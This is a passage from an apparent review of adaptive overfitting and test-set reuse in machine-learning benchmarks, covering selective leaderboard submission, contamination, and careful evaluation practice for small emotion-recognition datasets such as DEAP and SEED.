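| MNIST-1D | Recognise digits | 0.7 to 1.6 | 3 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Recognise objects | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| RTE | Does one text follow from another? | 1.3 to 2.8 | 5 | 0 |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | 1.0 to 1.6 | 5 | 1 |
| CoLA | Is a sentence grammatical? | 0.2 to 0.9 | 4 | 1 |

Tuning on the test set raised the average score for all 40 combinations of design and dataset, but in 35 of them the gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The gain was also false, as Fregonara and colleagues found when they tried the chosen CIFAR-10 settings on the replacement test set from Recht and colleagues. The models tuned on the original test set did no better there than the others.

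Only 2 of the 40 changed rank when every design was tuned on the test set, compared with 18 when only one was. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that older results tuned on the test set can still be compared with each other if researchers disclose what they did. They don't recommend tuning on the test set, and a new method tuned properly would be at a disadvantage against the old scores.

The experiment's result may be more favorable than results in practice, for two reasons. Every design got the same 30 attempts, whereas a well-funded team may try far more settings than its rivals. The settings were also drawn at random, so no score influenced the next attempt. The experiment therefore tested picking the best of many models and provides little evidence about adaptive reuse. Fregonara and colleagues warn that methods that learn from earlier attempts could overfit more.

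The rankings are also averages over 30 runs, while most published rankings rest on far fewer. In a single run, tuning everything on the test set reversed the order of 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 pairs formed by the eight designs, on average, depending on the dataset. But comparing two runs with no test-set tuning reversed even more pairs, between 2.5 and 7.2, so chance affected the ranking more than test-set tuning did.

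### Selective submission on language-model leaderboards

Unequal treatment is a concern on public rankings of language models. On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a question and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the site.

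In one test, the same model entered twice under different names got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two copies. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. That is correct, but selective publication exploits noise. With a margin of about 20 points either way, the best of 27 identical models would, on average, score about 20 points above their true rating. Meta's versions were presumably not identical, so part of any gain from choosing the best one would be real. LMArena also said that any company may enter as many private versions as the site has room for. Larger companies would still benefit more, because they have more versions to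 enter.

The site, now called Arena, updated its rules on 30 April 2026. A company that publishes a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it intends to release, and must release it within two weeks. Otherwise Arena removes the score until it can test the public version. These rules prevent a company from advertising one model's score and releasing another, but a company can still gain an advantage by testing many versions and choosing the one with the luckiest score.

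Companies can also train models specifically to score well on Arena. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of questions similar to those on the site. When they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. The gain should carry over to new questions from Arena's visitors, so this isn't adaptive overfitting as defined here, but it would similarly mislead anyone who reads the rating as a measure of general ability. Companies also had unequal access to the data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights together accounted for about 30%.

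### Contamination

Language models learn from huge collections of text, which may include the questions and answers of a public benchmark. This form of leakage, called contamination, can inflate a model's score even on its first test.

Contamination also weakens the argument from preserved rankings, which works best when every model has had a similar chance to benefit from the test data. If only some companies' training text contains the answers, the effect may be closer to the 18 rank changes Fregonara and colleagues saw when one design had an advantage than to the 2 they saw when all designs did.

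The same problem also affects research on overfitting. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that their agents might have remembered parts of well-known validation sets from training, in which case a 32-token recipe would not have been their only source of information. They think this is unlikely because the agents improved gradually and did worse with very short recipes. They also banned pretrained models on tasks where those models' training data might overlap with the validation set. Datasets collected after the agents' training ended would be a better safeguard.

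Some benchmarks, including LiveBench, regularly replace their questions for this reason. Yet Allouah and Duchi's attack on a single edition of LiveBench produced false winners in 76% of trials, even with one overall score. New questions help prevent models from being tested on answers they have already seen, but developers can start adapting to them as soon as the first scores come out.

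## Do the findings from large benchmarks apply to small emotion datasets?

The reassuring results from ImageNet and Kaggle came mostly from test sets with thousands of independent examples and a single main score. Few emotion datasets are like this. Most of the differences should make adaptive overfitting worse and a couple should make it milder, but no published study seems to have measured the overall effect on an emotion dataset. The available evidence is indirect, and some comes from outside the field.

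### How emotion datasets differ

| Condition | Effect on adaptive overfitting | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of people | Raises it | Theory, and results from other fields |
| Two to eight classes | Raises it | Proof and simulations |
| Noisy labels | Probably raises it | Reasoning from the theory |
| Continuous targets | Probably raises it | Reasoning, not tested |
| Several scores per model | Raises it | Proof, and deliberate attacks on language-model benchmarks |
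| Similar models | Lowers it | Measured on ImageNet, assumed for emotion |
| Fewer attempts | Lowers it | Reasoning, since nobody counts unpublished attempts |

The gain from picking the best of many models shrinks with the square root of the number of test examples, and so does the worst-case gain from adaptive reuse in a two-class problem. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 pictures and DEAP has 1,280 trials, so with everything else equal, luck would move scores about six times as much on DEAP, or fourteen times as much with the effective sample size of 261 from the earlier example. Experiments by Fregonara and colleagues are consistent with this. The gain from tuning on the test set was smallest on CIFAR-10, where they had 60,000 pictures to divide up, and largest on RTE, a text dataset with 2,767 examples.

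The figure of 261 is based on an assumed correlation of 0.1 between a program's results on two trials from the same person. Results from Baah-Mensah and Owusu allow a rough check of this assumption for speech. They tested a wav2vec 2.0 model on RAVDESS in six groups of four unfamiliar actors, with 240 clips per group. Accuracy averaged 71%, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points between groups, whereas independent clips would give about 2.9. A correlation of about 0.1 between clips from the same actor would explain the extra variation, and 240 clips would then give about as much information as 34 independent ones. The same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.04 on SAVEE and almost zero on EMO-DB. These estimates are crude, because they come from ten groups at most and each group had a separately trained model.

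Having few classes removes a protection that ImageNet enjoys. Feldman and colleagues attacked ImageNet with help from a good existing model, and their best attack inflated accuracy by only about three points after 5,000 submissions. The majority-vote attack described earlier gains nine points on 1,280 two-class trials with a hundred. Their upper limit on overfitting is roughly proportional to

√(k / (m × n))

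for k submissions, m classes and n examples, as long as k is small compared with n/m. Going from two classes to AffectNet's eight therefore only halves the limit.

Even that may overstate the protection. Feldman and colleagues strengthened their attack by considering only the few labels the existing model rated most likely for each picture. When two labels are left, the problem effectively has two classes. Emotion models often leave a similar choice between two labels. In *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025), Mitra, Romana and colleagues found that their model ranked "neutral" first and "sad" second for most clips labelled sad.

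Label noise matters because, as explained earlier, false gains come from the trials on which a model can only guess. A two-class model with 95% accuracy guesses on about 10% of trials, and one with 65% accuracy guesses on about 70%, so the same number of submissions could inflate the weaker model's score about 2.6 times as much. If people can't agree on a trial's label, even better models will have to guess it, so lucky guesses can still raise their scores. This is reasoning from the theory, and nobody appears to have tested it on emotion labels.

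A second problem with labels is less obviously a matter of luck. Engstrom and colleagues point out that repeated selection could favour models sensitive to the exact people who labelled the test set. A model could become better at predicting how IEMOCAP's three student raters label speech without becoming better at predicting what other listeners hear. Its score would hold up on new recordings judged by the same students but fall if other people judged them.

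Continuous targets are harder to assess. Researchers usually score predictions of arousal or valence with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every prediction equals the rating and falls when the predictions have the wrong order, average or spread. Fregonara and colleagues tested only classification, but they cite earlier work suggesting that overfitting may be worse for continuous targets. One plausible reason is that extreme ratings influence a correlation more than ratings near the average. If a few expressive speakers supply most of the extreme ratings, the score depends mainly on those speakers.

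When each model gets several scores, a team has more ways to claim a record. On one test set, Mitra and colleagues' model built on Whisper, a speech-recognition network, was best for valence, while models built on HuBERT and WavLM were best for arousal. Allouah and Duchi showed that about log k criteria, where k is the number of submissions, can be enough to produce the worst case for reuse in general. For a hundred submissions, log k is 4.6. DEAP already has four ratings, and the choice between accuracy and F1 adds more criteria. The theory leaves out constants, so this comparison is only suggestive.

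On the other hand, many speech teams build on the same few pretrained networks, so their models probably fail on many of the same clips. Picking the highest-scoring model would then inflate the score less, as happened on ImageNet. Emotion datasets also get fewer attempts. The search by Khan and colleagues left 385 papers for DEAP, while one Kaggle competition had 35,247 submissions. But a paper may have hundreds of unpublished attempts behind it, and a case from brain imaging suggests that several hundred can be enough to overfit.

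### An autism challenge with withheld data

Like emotion recognition, research on diagnosing autism from brain scans has many small studies, many possible analyses and some very high published scores. *Insights from an autism imaging biomarker challenge*, by Traut, Heuer and colleagues (2022), cites a paper that reported accuracy above 95% on 50 autistic people and 42 others. The team wanted to know how well diagnostic programs perform when their developers can't see the test data.

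In 2018 the organisers gave entrants scans from 1,150 people and kept scans from 967 others private. Entrants submitted code and received its cross-validated score on the public data. At the end, each entrant chose one submission, which the organisers trained on the public data and tested on the private data. The measure was AUC, the probability that a program ranks a randomly chosen autistic person above a randomly chosen non-autistic person. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

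Over the two months of the challenge, public scores rose without a comparable rise in private scores. Final submissions with a public AUC between 0.6 and 0.8 did about equally well on the private data, but those above 0.8 did not keep their advantage. Deep-learning programs overfitted strongly, while many simpler ones scored between 0.7 and 0.8 on both the public and private data.

Because the public scores came from cross-validation, a program couldn't earn a high one just by memorising its training data. Traut and colleagues think the entrants probably adjusted their methods and settings to raise the public score, and so fitted its noise, even though the prizes depended only on the private score.

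The real progress was small. The organisers' starter program divided the brain into 39 regions and reached a private AUC of 0.716. Using 249 regions instead raised that to 0.790. The best submission reached 0.799, so everything else the entrants tried added less than 0.01.

The paper reports about 720 submissions from 146 participants in one place and 589 from 61 teams in another. Neither figure includes the tests that entrants ran on their own computers, so the amount of tuning behind these results is unknown.

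Distribution shift is a less convincing explanation for the lost advantage. The private set included people scanned at a Paris hospital that had supplied no public data, but the ten best programs did slightly better on those people than on the rest, with a median AUC of 0.809 against 0.768. The organisers chose those ten programs for their private scores, so they may not represent the programs that overfitted. A separate dataset from a European project did show a shift, as a combination of the ten best programs fell from 0.80 to 0.72, but the programs kept roughly the same order as on the private data.

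The challenge had 36 times as many people in its public dataset as DEAP has, and each person counted once. If tuning could produce misleading scores there in two months, it should be easier on DEAP's 32 people over more than a decade. This is an inference, because brain scans and emotion recordings differ in many ways, but it fits the Kaggle results, where the large gaps came mostly from competitions with very small test sets. The evidence concerns teams tuning their own methods, so it doesn't show how much overfitting accumulates when each paper builds on the last.

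### Old and new releases of one dataset

Researchers could test this directly by copying what Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet. They would collect new recordings using an old dataset's protocol, have similar raters label them, and run existing models on them without retraining. If later models' scores dropped more than those of earlier models, adaptive overfitting would be a likely cause. No such test appears to have been published for an emotion dataset.

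The nearest substitute comes from MSP-Podcast, a collection of podcast clips released in stages. According to *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (2025), the final release has 409 hours of speech from more than 3,641 speakers. Mitra and colleagues scored the same four models on two of its test sets, one from release 1.6 with 51 speakers and one from release 1.11 with 244. The table shows the concordance correlation on each test set.

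| Input to the model | Arousal, 1.6 | Arousal, 1.11 | Valence, 1.6 | Valence, 1.11 | Dominance, 1.6 | Dominance, 1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic sound measurements | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| HuBERT | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| WavLM | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Whisper | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

For arousal, every model's score fell by 0.10 or 0.11, including that of the simple model, which uses only pitch and the strength of different frequencies. If years of reuse had inflated the pretrained networks' scores, those scores should have fallen more than the simple model's. They didn't, so the newer test is probably just harder. The pattern for dominance is nearly the same.

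The results were different for valence, where the three pretrained networks lost 0.06 or 0.07 on the newer test set and the simple model gained 0.05. Valence is also where switching to pretrained networks has helped most, so this pattern would be expected if some of that progress were specific to the older test set. But the simple model predicted valence poorly on both test sets, and the older set has only 51 speakers, so the model's gain could be due to chance. The four models ranked in the same order for valence on both test sets.

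The comparison has other limits. Mitra and colleagues trained all four models on release 1.11 and used its validation set to decide when to stop, so any special advantage on the older test would come mainly from design choices inherited from earlier work. They don't state whether the two test sets share recordings. *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* describes changes to the collection protocol over time, so the releases aren't repeated samples from one fixed source.

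A second pair of datasets comes close to a replication. *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026) compares MSP-Podcast with BIIC-Podcast, which has the same kind of recordings and the same annotation protocol. But BIIC-Podcast is in Taiwanese Mandarin rather than English, so a drop in a model's performance would reflect the change of language as well as any overfitting.

### Why a drop on another dataset proves little

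Tests across different datasets are much more common, and they often show large drops in accuracy. *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems* (2026) tested three face models (POSTER++, DAN and DMUE) on the photo datasets AffectNet, RAF-DB and ExpW. All three models did worse on datasets they hadn't trained on. When trained on RAF-DB, DAN correctly classified 76% of RAF-DB's test pictures but only 37% of ExpW's.

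Differences between the datasets would lower DAN's score even if nobody had ever reused RAF-DB's test set, so the 39-point drop shouldn't be read as overfitting. When trained and tested on the same dataset, the three models averaged 83% on RAF-DB and 66% on ExpW, so ExpW is harder. Their average F1 on ExpW was only 48, which the paper attributes to some emotions being much more common than others. A model that has learned how often each emotion appears in RAF-DB will also make poor guesses on a dataset with a different mix.

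How well a model appears to perform on new data can depend heavily on which dataset is used to test it. In *Critically examining the Domain Generalizability of Facial Expression Recognition models* (2021), training on laboratory recordings led to 73% accuracy on EmotioNet but only 31% on SFEW, although both were collected outside the laboratory. Testing on just one of them could have made the training look like either a success or a failure.

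Leakage in the original study could also explain a lower score on new data. Baah-Mensah and Owusu retested one model on EARS, a dataset with 107 speakers. The model scored 80% when the training and test data shared speakers and 50% when they didn't. A researcher who trusted the 80% and then tried the model on a new dataset would see a fall of 30 points or more that wasn't caused by adaptive reuse.

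A small drop is more informative, because it limits how large the overfitting could be unless the new dataset is easier. Mitra and colleagues tested their models on CMU-MOSEI, a larger dataset related to CMU-MOSI, and on five hours of their own recordings from 85 people. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Input to the model | MSP-Podcast 1.11 | CMU-MOSEI | Own recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic sound measurements | 58% | 56% | 34% |
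| HuBERT | 67% | 66% | 64% |
| WavLM | 69% | 69% | 67% |
| Whisper | 68% | 68% | 65% |

The pretrained networks lost three points at most, while the simple model lost 24 on the team's own recordings. The drop was smaller for the newer, more heavily developed inputs. This result may not apply to models developed on IEMOCAP's ten actors or DEAP's 32 volunteers, because MSP-Podcast is far larger and more varied than either dataset.

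Comparing many models on one new dataset is better still, because the dataset's difficulty affects them all. Tutuianu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Deep Facial Expression Recognition*, collected new photographs and used them to rank 23 common networks trained on existing face datasets. They wanted to know which networks work in practical settings, so they retrained every network under one protocol. Detecting overfitting would require testing the published models unchanged and checking whether performance dropped more for the later ones.

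In *Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks for Spoken Emotion Recognition* (2020), Keesing, Watson and Witbrock tested whether network designs work across different speech datasets. They rebuilt four networks published between 2017 and 2019 and tried them on 15 datasets. They trained and tested within one dataset at a time, with no speaker in both the training and test data, so they didn't test whether a network trained on one dataset works on another. For comparison, they used a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, with a standard set of sound measurements from 2009.

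On 7 of the 15 datasets, the older method beat every version of the four networks, but on IEMOCAP the best network beat it by 1.3 points. This could be because designers had fitted their networks to a few familiar datasets, but it could also reflect uneven tuning. Keesing and colleagues tuned the older classifier and mostly left the networks' settings alone, and they name the lack of tuning as a likely reason for the networks' weak results.

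Many published EEG comparisons rerun old methods on old data. In one of them, *LibEER*, scores averaged 3.85% below the published ones. Distribution shift can't explain the gap because the recordings were the same, but for that same reason the rerun can't reveal adaptive overfitting. However, none of the original set-ups that *LibEER* lists had separate training, validation and test sets, so researchers may well have used test scores to choose between versions of a method.

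### Pretrained models that may have seen the test

A pretrained model's training data could already include text from the emotion dataset used to test it. MELD, a popular dataset for emotion in conversation, takes its lines from the sitcom *Friends*, whose scripts are easy to find online. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) describes GoEmotions as a dataset of English Reddit comments. The web text used to train a language model may include both the scripts and the comments.

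Reading the text is less serious than seeing the labels. A script of *Friends* doesn't include the labels that raters chose for each line from MELD's seven emotions, although a model that remembers the scene may know why a character is upset. Some models are exposed more directly, by training on the labelled dataset. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) warns that IEMOCAP and CREMA-D, another speech dataset, are widely used to train audio models and also appear as tasks in benchmarks for those models.

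*Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (2025) tested for contamination in speech recognition by training language models from scratch with and without 82 books that contain sentences from LibriSpeech, a standard test of transcription. The contaminated models gave higher probability to the leaked sentences and lower probability to other sentences. Adding more unrelated training text didn't noticeably weaken the effect on the leaked sentences. Contamination may do more harm in speech recognition than in emotion recognition, because in speech recognition the leaked sentence is the correct answer. No similar experiment seems to exist for an emotion dataset.

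Mitra and colleagues' results offer an indirect check. Whisper was pretrained on 680,000 hours of web audio, which could include some of the podcasts in MSP-Podcast. HuBERT was pretrained on audiobooks, so its data almost certainly didn't include them. If pretraining on the podcasts had helped Whisper, its score should have dropped more than HuBERT's on the team's own recordings. Both scores dropped three points. The check is weak, because the new set is small and nobody knows which podcasts were in Whisper's pretraining data. It also can't detect the effect of training on emotion labels, because neither network's pretraining included any.

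## How can a single study keep its test data untouched?

A team can keep its own choices from depending on its test data, mostly by doing ordinary steps in the right order, though it can't undo what earlier researchers have already learned from a public dataset. The small number of people in emotion datasets is a harder problem, because any group a team sets aside for testing will be small.

### The order of the steps

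A team might want to use a dataset the size of DEAP, with 32 people and 40 trials per person, to show that its model works on people who weren't in the training data.

1. Split by person. Pick six people at random as the test set (240 trials) and put their files out of reach. Use the other 26 people (1,040 trials) for everything else.
2. Cut the trials into segments, if the model needs them. Because the split came first, all segments of a trial stay on the same side.
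3. Normalise. Compute each measurement's mean and standard deviation from the training people, and use those numbers to rescale everyone's data.
4. Select features using only the training people.
5. Tune. Choose the settings and the number of training passes by cross-validation within the 26 people, repeating steps 3 and 4 in each round on that round's training people.
6. Retrain the chosen version on all 26 people and score it once on the six.

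The same rule covers anything else that learns from data. Varanka and colleagues warn of three less obvious leaks in micro-expression research. A team might extract features with a network pretrained on the test clips, add synthetic training clips from a generator that was trained on the test clips, or automatically search for the best network design using the same data as the final evaluation.

Some datasets are processed before a team downloads them. Suo and colleagues fitted their own scaling on training data only, but they started from SEED's released features, which had already been smoothed, and they did not reconstruct that smoothing. A team using such features should disclose the earlier processing or start from the raw recordings.

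If the claim concerns people whose data the model was trained on, such as the owner of a calibrated headset, the team should split by whole trial instead. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) recommends holding out entire blocks or sessions, because trials recorded close together share slow drifts in the signal. With one session of 40 trials, that could mean training on the first 30 and testing on the last 10. A team can test on people in the training data without dividing any trial between training and test data. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026) equates such testing with pooling everyone's segments and splitting them at random, which it rejects.

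Splitting by person still puts the same videos in both the training and test sets. To test on new people and new videos together, as Xu and Plataniotis did, the team could hold out six people and eight videos. It would train on the other 26 people watching the other 32 videos (832 trials) and test on the six held-out people watching the eight held-out videos (48 trials). It would discard the 208 trials in which training people watched test videos. In the remaining 192 trials, test people watched training videos, so the difference between the model's scores on these trials and on the 48 indicates how much it relies on having seen a video before. Rotating through all the groups of people and videos keeps the result from depending on one unusually hard set of videos.

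### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation lets everyone serve as a test person without influencing the settings of the model that they test. It consists of two loops, one inside the other. With 32 people in four groups of eight and five candidate settings, it works like this:

1. Set aside one group of eight people (the outer loop).
2. Divide the other 24 into three groups of eight. For each of the five settings, train on two groups and test on the third, rotate until each group has been the test group, and average the three scores (the inner loop).
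3. Train a model with the best setting on all 24 people, and score it once on the eight people set aside.
4. Repeat with the next group until all four have had a turn, then average the four outer scores.

The inner loop trains 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 models and step 3 adds four, for a total of 64. Ordinary four-fold cross-validation of the same five settings would train 20. *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of models per setting as the number of outer folds times the number of inner folds. If both loops leave out one of n people at a time, that is n × (n − 1). With 32 people and five settings, the inner loop would train 4,960 models and step 3 would add 32.

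Del Pup and colleagues trained more than 100,000 EEG models to compare ways of splitting data. In their ordinary cross-validation, the people used to decide when to stop training also supplied the final score. In the version that left out one person at a time, a network called DeepConvNet looked best at detecting Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease, with median accuracies of 100% and 91%. With nested cross-validation, the smallest network, ShallowConvNet, did best.

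The difference was slight on a third task, telling left-fist from right-fist movements. In that task, each person supplied examples of every class, as in most emotion datasets, whereas in the disease tasks all of a person's recordings had the same label. The difference in emotion recognition may therefore be closer to that in the fist task than to those in the disease tasks.

Nested cross-validation doesn't prevent a team from looking at the outer average, changing a filter and running all 64 models again. If the team keeps the version with the best outer average, it has used the outer groups as validation data. Choosing the best of twenty such reruns inflates the score in the same way as choosing the best of twenty models.

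### Tuning on scrambled brain data

Hosseini, Powell and colleagues (2020), in *I tried a bunch of things*, showed how tuning under ordinary cross-validation can produce misleadingly high accuracy. They used EEG from 24 people who watched for digits in streams of letters. A classifier had to tell whether each trial contained one digit or two. The researchers first shuffled each person's trial labels, so the true AUC of any classifier was 0.5, the same as guessing.

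Their first experiment imitated a team that makes a single choice. They randomly assigned 12 people to a tuning group and reserved the other 12. They used five-fold cross-validation on the tuning group to compare 40 versions of the analysis (four types of classifier, each with ten values of a setting that limits its complexity). They then applied the best-scoring version to the reserved group. Over 1,000 repetitions, the best-scoring version's average AUC was 0.516 in the tuning group and 0.500 in the reserved group.

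That gain is small, probably in part because each score was already an average over 12 people and many moments in the trial, but it could still mislead. In one example that Hosseini and colleagues picked out, the winner's result in the tuning group was significant by a standard test, and accuracy stayed above chance long after the digit appeared. Researchers often interpret such a pattern as a trace of working memory.

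The second experiment simulated a team that keeps adjusting its analysis. The researchers described each trial by 64 frequency values, each multiplied by a weight. An algorithm cross-validated ten random sets of weights, kept the best set, made ten slightly altered copies of it, and continued this way for 400 rounds. The researchers kept 15% of the trials out of the tuning and ran the whole experiment 16 times. All 16 final analyses scored significantly above chance on the tuning data, but only one did so on the reserved trials, about as many as expected by chance at the 0.05 level.

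An earlier version of the paper, also titled *I Tried a Bunch of Things* (Skocik, Collins and colleagues, 2016), measured the effect on data from 30 people. After 200 rounds, the average AUC rose from 0.50 to 0.63 on the tuning data but went from 0.52 to 0.49 on the reserved trials.

Every round kept its training and test trials separate. The false accuracy arose because the algorithm used each round's scores to choose the next weights, which is adaptive reuse within a single study. It evaluated 4,000 sets of weights, more than anyone would try by hand, but automated searches of this size are easy to run.

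### The lock box

Hosseini and colleagues recommend a lock box, which is data that a team sets aside at the start and opens once, after fixing every step of the analysis. In the procedure above, the six test people are a lock box. The team should publish the lock-box score next to the development score, even though the lock-box score will probably be lower. A lock box lets the team find out whether overfitting happened during development, but doesn't prevent it.

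If the lock-box score is disappointing, the team can try a new analysis but needs new data to test it. The data can come from new participants or from a second group set aside at the start. Dividing the same 32 people into new groups isn't enough, because the team has already learned from all of them.

Hosseini and colleagues also allow a team to open the same box of test data more than once if it corrects its statistics for the number of openings. The team should then report every score in order and explain what changed in between. For two openings, a simple correction is to give each score a 97.5% confidence interval instead of the usual 95%. This is enough if the team chose its second analysis before opening the box. If it based the second analysis on the first score, it needs a larger correction, because a different score would have led to a different analysis.

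On a public dataset, a lock box protects against the team's own tuning but not against what the team has learned from earlier papers that reported results on the same people.

### Blind analysis

In a blind analysis, researchers develop their method without seeing the result they care about. Particle physicists adopted the practice after several false discoveries. In one, a 1967 paper reported that the signal of the A2 particle had two peaks instead of one. The second peak disappeared with more data and seems to have come from choosing data inappropriately.

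For emotion data, a team could shuffle the high and low valence labels, then add a weak artificial signal to the trials now labelled "high". It would adjust its filters, electrodes and time window until the program detected that signal reliably. Then it would freeze the settings, remove the artificial signal, restore the real labels and run the analysis once. The team could also tune the settings on an unrelated comparison, such as distinguishing EEG recorded during a video from EEG recorded at rest.

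Unlike a lock box, this approach lets the team use data from all 32 people for both development and the final estimate. But the team can't see how well it is predicting valence, so it may settle on a poor method, especially if real emotional responses differ greatly from the artificial signal. Anyone can download the true labels of a public dataset, so readers have to trust that the team didn't look at them.

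Hosseini and colleagues recommend different methods for different situations. Nested cross-validation suits a study in which software does all the tuning and nobody needs to know which settings were selected, since these may differ between outer folds. A lock box is better when people tune partly by hand or when the settings themselves are of interest, for example because they identify a brain region. Blind analysis suits a search for something like the right time window. A team that fixes its whole analysis in advance can use ordinary cross-validation on all the data, as long as it changes nothing after seeing the score.

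### Three inexpensive checks

A team can shuffle the labels and rerun its entire procedure, including feature selection and tuning. If the score doesn't fall to chance, something in the procedure is inflating it. The shuffle has to come before tuning. In their second experiment, Hosseini and colleagues used a significance test that shuffled the labels only after tuning had finished, then retrained the classifier with the final weights. The test therefore didn't measure what tuning could achieve on meaningless labels, and all 16 false results passed it.

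The team should shuffle the labels of whole trials, not of individual segments. If every segment gets its own random label, a model gains nothing by matching segments from the same trial, so the check will miss that leak. In the scrambled-label test described earlier, Xu and Plataniotis shuffled whole blocks, each with one person watching one video. This table compares the scores with scrambled and real labels for new people and unfamiliar clips in FACED. Guessing would score 50%.

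| System | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| CLISA | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| MSHCL | 74.0% | 58.4% |
| DAEST | 61.0% | 60.1% |

Without the shuffled runs, 60% would look like modest success on unfamiliar clips. Yet CLISA and DAEST did about as well with meaningless labels.

One shuffled run is enough to expose a large leak. A significance test at the 0.05 level needs at least 19, because even if the real labels carried no information, the real run would score higher than all 19 shuffled runs one time in twenty by luck. In the nested example above, 19 runs would mean training 1,216 extra models. Shuffling breaks the link between a film clip and its emotion, so the check can't reveal that a model is recognising clips. It also can't detect choices that earlier papers fitted to the real labels.

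The second check is to compare the model with a rule that ignores the recording. For people who aren't in the training set, the rule can predict the training set's most common label or average rating. For people who are, it can predict each person's own most common label or average rating from their training trials. If someone rated 27 of 40 videos high, always predicting "high" for that person is right 67.5% of the time.

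Correlations need this comparison too. Suppose a quarter of the variation in ratings comes from some people giving higher ratings on average than others. Predicting each person's average would then give a correlation of 0.5 with the ratings, without detecting any change in what a person feels.

Varanka and colleagues found that such baselines were missing from earlier micro-expression research. The dummy program that beat NMER in their test on facial muscle movements also beat LBP-TOP, a common benchmark in the field. A support vector machine given simple measurements of motion between two video frames did better than several deep networks and came within about four points of the best one.

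The third check is to calculate the confidence interval over people instead of segments. Suo and colleagues first averaged each participant's results over sessions and repeated splits, leaving one number per person. They then drew 15 people at random from their 15, allowing repeats, and recalculated the average. They did this 20,000 times and reported the range that held the middle 95% of the averages. Using more splits didn't increase their sample size of 15.

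F1 needs extra care because a test person may have only a few clips. Varanka and colleagues found that averaging F1 across folds gave a score well below the F1 calculated from all predictions together. A team can avoid this by drawing people at random in the same way, pooling their predictions and calculating F1 once per draw.

### How much six people can tell us

When Xu and Plataniotis reran CLISA and DAEST on SEED, leaving out one person at a time, average accuracy was about 85%. The standard deviation between people was about 6.6 points. With six test people, the standard error of the average is 6.6/√6, or 2.7 points. A 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors either way, instead of the usual 1.96, because six people give only a rough estimate of the spread. The interval is therefore 85% ± 6.9 points, or about 78% to 92%. (Random redrawing, as in Suo and colleagues' method, would make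 the interval about 30% too narrow with so few people.)

The spread on SEED is only a guide for other datasets. Each person in DEAP has only 40 trials, so the scores of a program that guesses would vary between people with a standard deviation of 7.9 points through luck alone. If its results on two trials from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, as in the earlier example, the standard deviation would be 17.5 points. The table shows the margin either side of the average, in percentage points, assuming that people's scores are independent.

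| Test people | SD of 6.6 (SEED) | SD of 7.9 (guessing, independent trials) | SD of 17.5 (guessing, correlated trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | ±6.9 | ±8.3 | ±18.4 |
| 32 | ±2.4 | ±2.8 | ±6.3 |
| 100 | ±1.3 | ±1.6 | ±3.5 |

Even in the middle column, a model that scored 58% on six people would have an interval from just under 50% to 66%, so the score could still come from guessing. A six-person lock box could probably reveal a false gain of 20 points, like those from tuning on DEAP's test trials, but it couldn't confirm an improvement of two or three points. Comparing two models person by person helps, because someone whose signals are hard to read will lower both models' scores.

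### Cross-validation or a second dataset?

Cross-validation tests on all 32 people, which seems to cut the margin on SEED-like data from 6.9 points to 2.4. The real margin is wider because the models in different rounds share much of their training data, so their scores aren't independent. *Cross-validation* (2021) proposes a two-loop method for measuring this uncertainty. It is also called nested cross-validation, although it isn't meant for tuning. Its intervals contained the true error more reliably than ordinary ones. *Is K-fold cross validation the best model selection method for Machine Learning?* (2024) found the same improvement, but in small samples the intervals were erratic and often wider than necessary.

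Del Pup and colleagues argue against relying on a single held-out group when a dataset has only a few dozen people, because the result depends too much on who is in the group. They found that some splits favoured one network over another. Nested cross-validation is the better default for a dataset like DEAP if software can do all the tuning. A team that tunes by hand still needs a lock box and has to accept a wide confidence interval, because the test group is small.

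Testing on a second dataset avoids using up scarce participants and shows whether a model works on another laboratory's recordings. But distribution shift can also lower the score there. A lock box drawn from the original dataset mostly avoids that shift.

Varanka and colleagues' CD6ME, the six-dataset micro-expression test described earlier, takes this approach further by using each dataset in turn to test a model trained on the other five. It has 2,031 clips from 240 people. The labels are 12 facial muscle movements rather than emotions, because laboratories assign emotions to clips in different ways, while trained coders label the movements using a common system. The protocol needs six models, whereas the 2019 competition needed 68 because it left out one person at a time.

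Using six datasets also shows how misleading a single second dataset could be. The best network overall, SSSNet, had an F1 of 46.3 on CASME II but only 33.1 on the older CASME. A team that tested on only one of these would have reached quite different conclusions about how well the network works elsewhere, depending on which one it chose.

The six datasets aren't completely separate sources, because all the clips come from laboratories and the three CASME datasets draw on the same set of 13 emotional videos. A team could also overfit to the protocol by adjusting its model to raise the six-dataset average. To prevent that, it could tune in an inner loop that uses only the five training datasets, holding out each in turn. This would require training 6 × 5 = 30 models for each setting it tried, plus six final ones.

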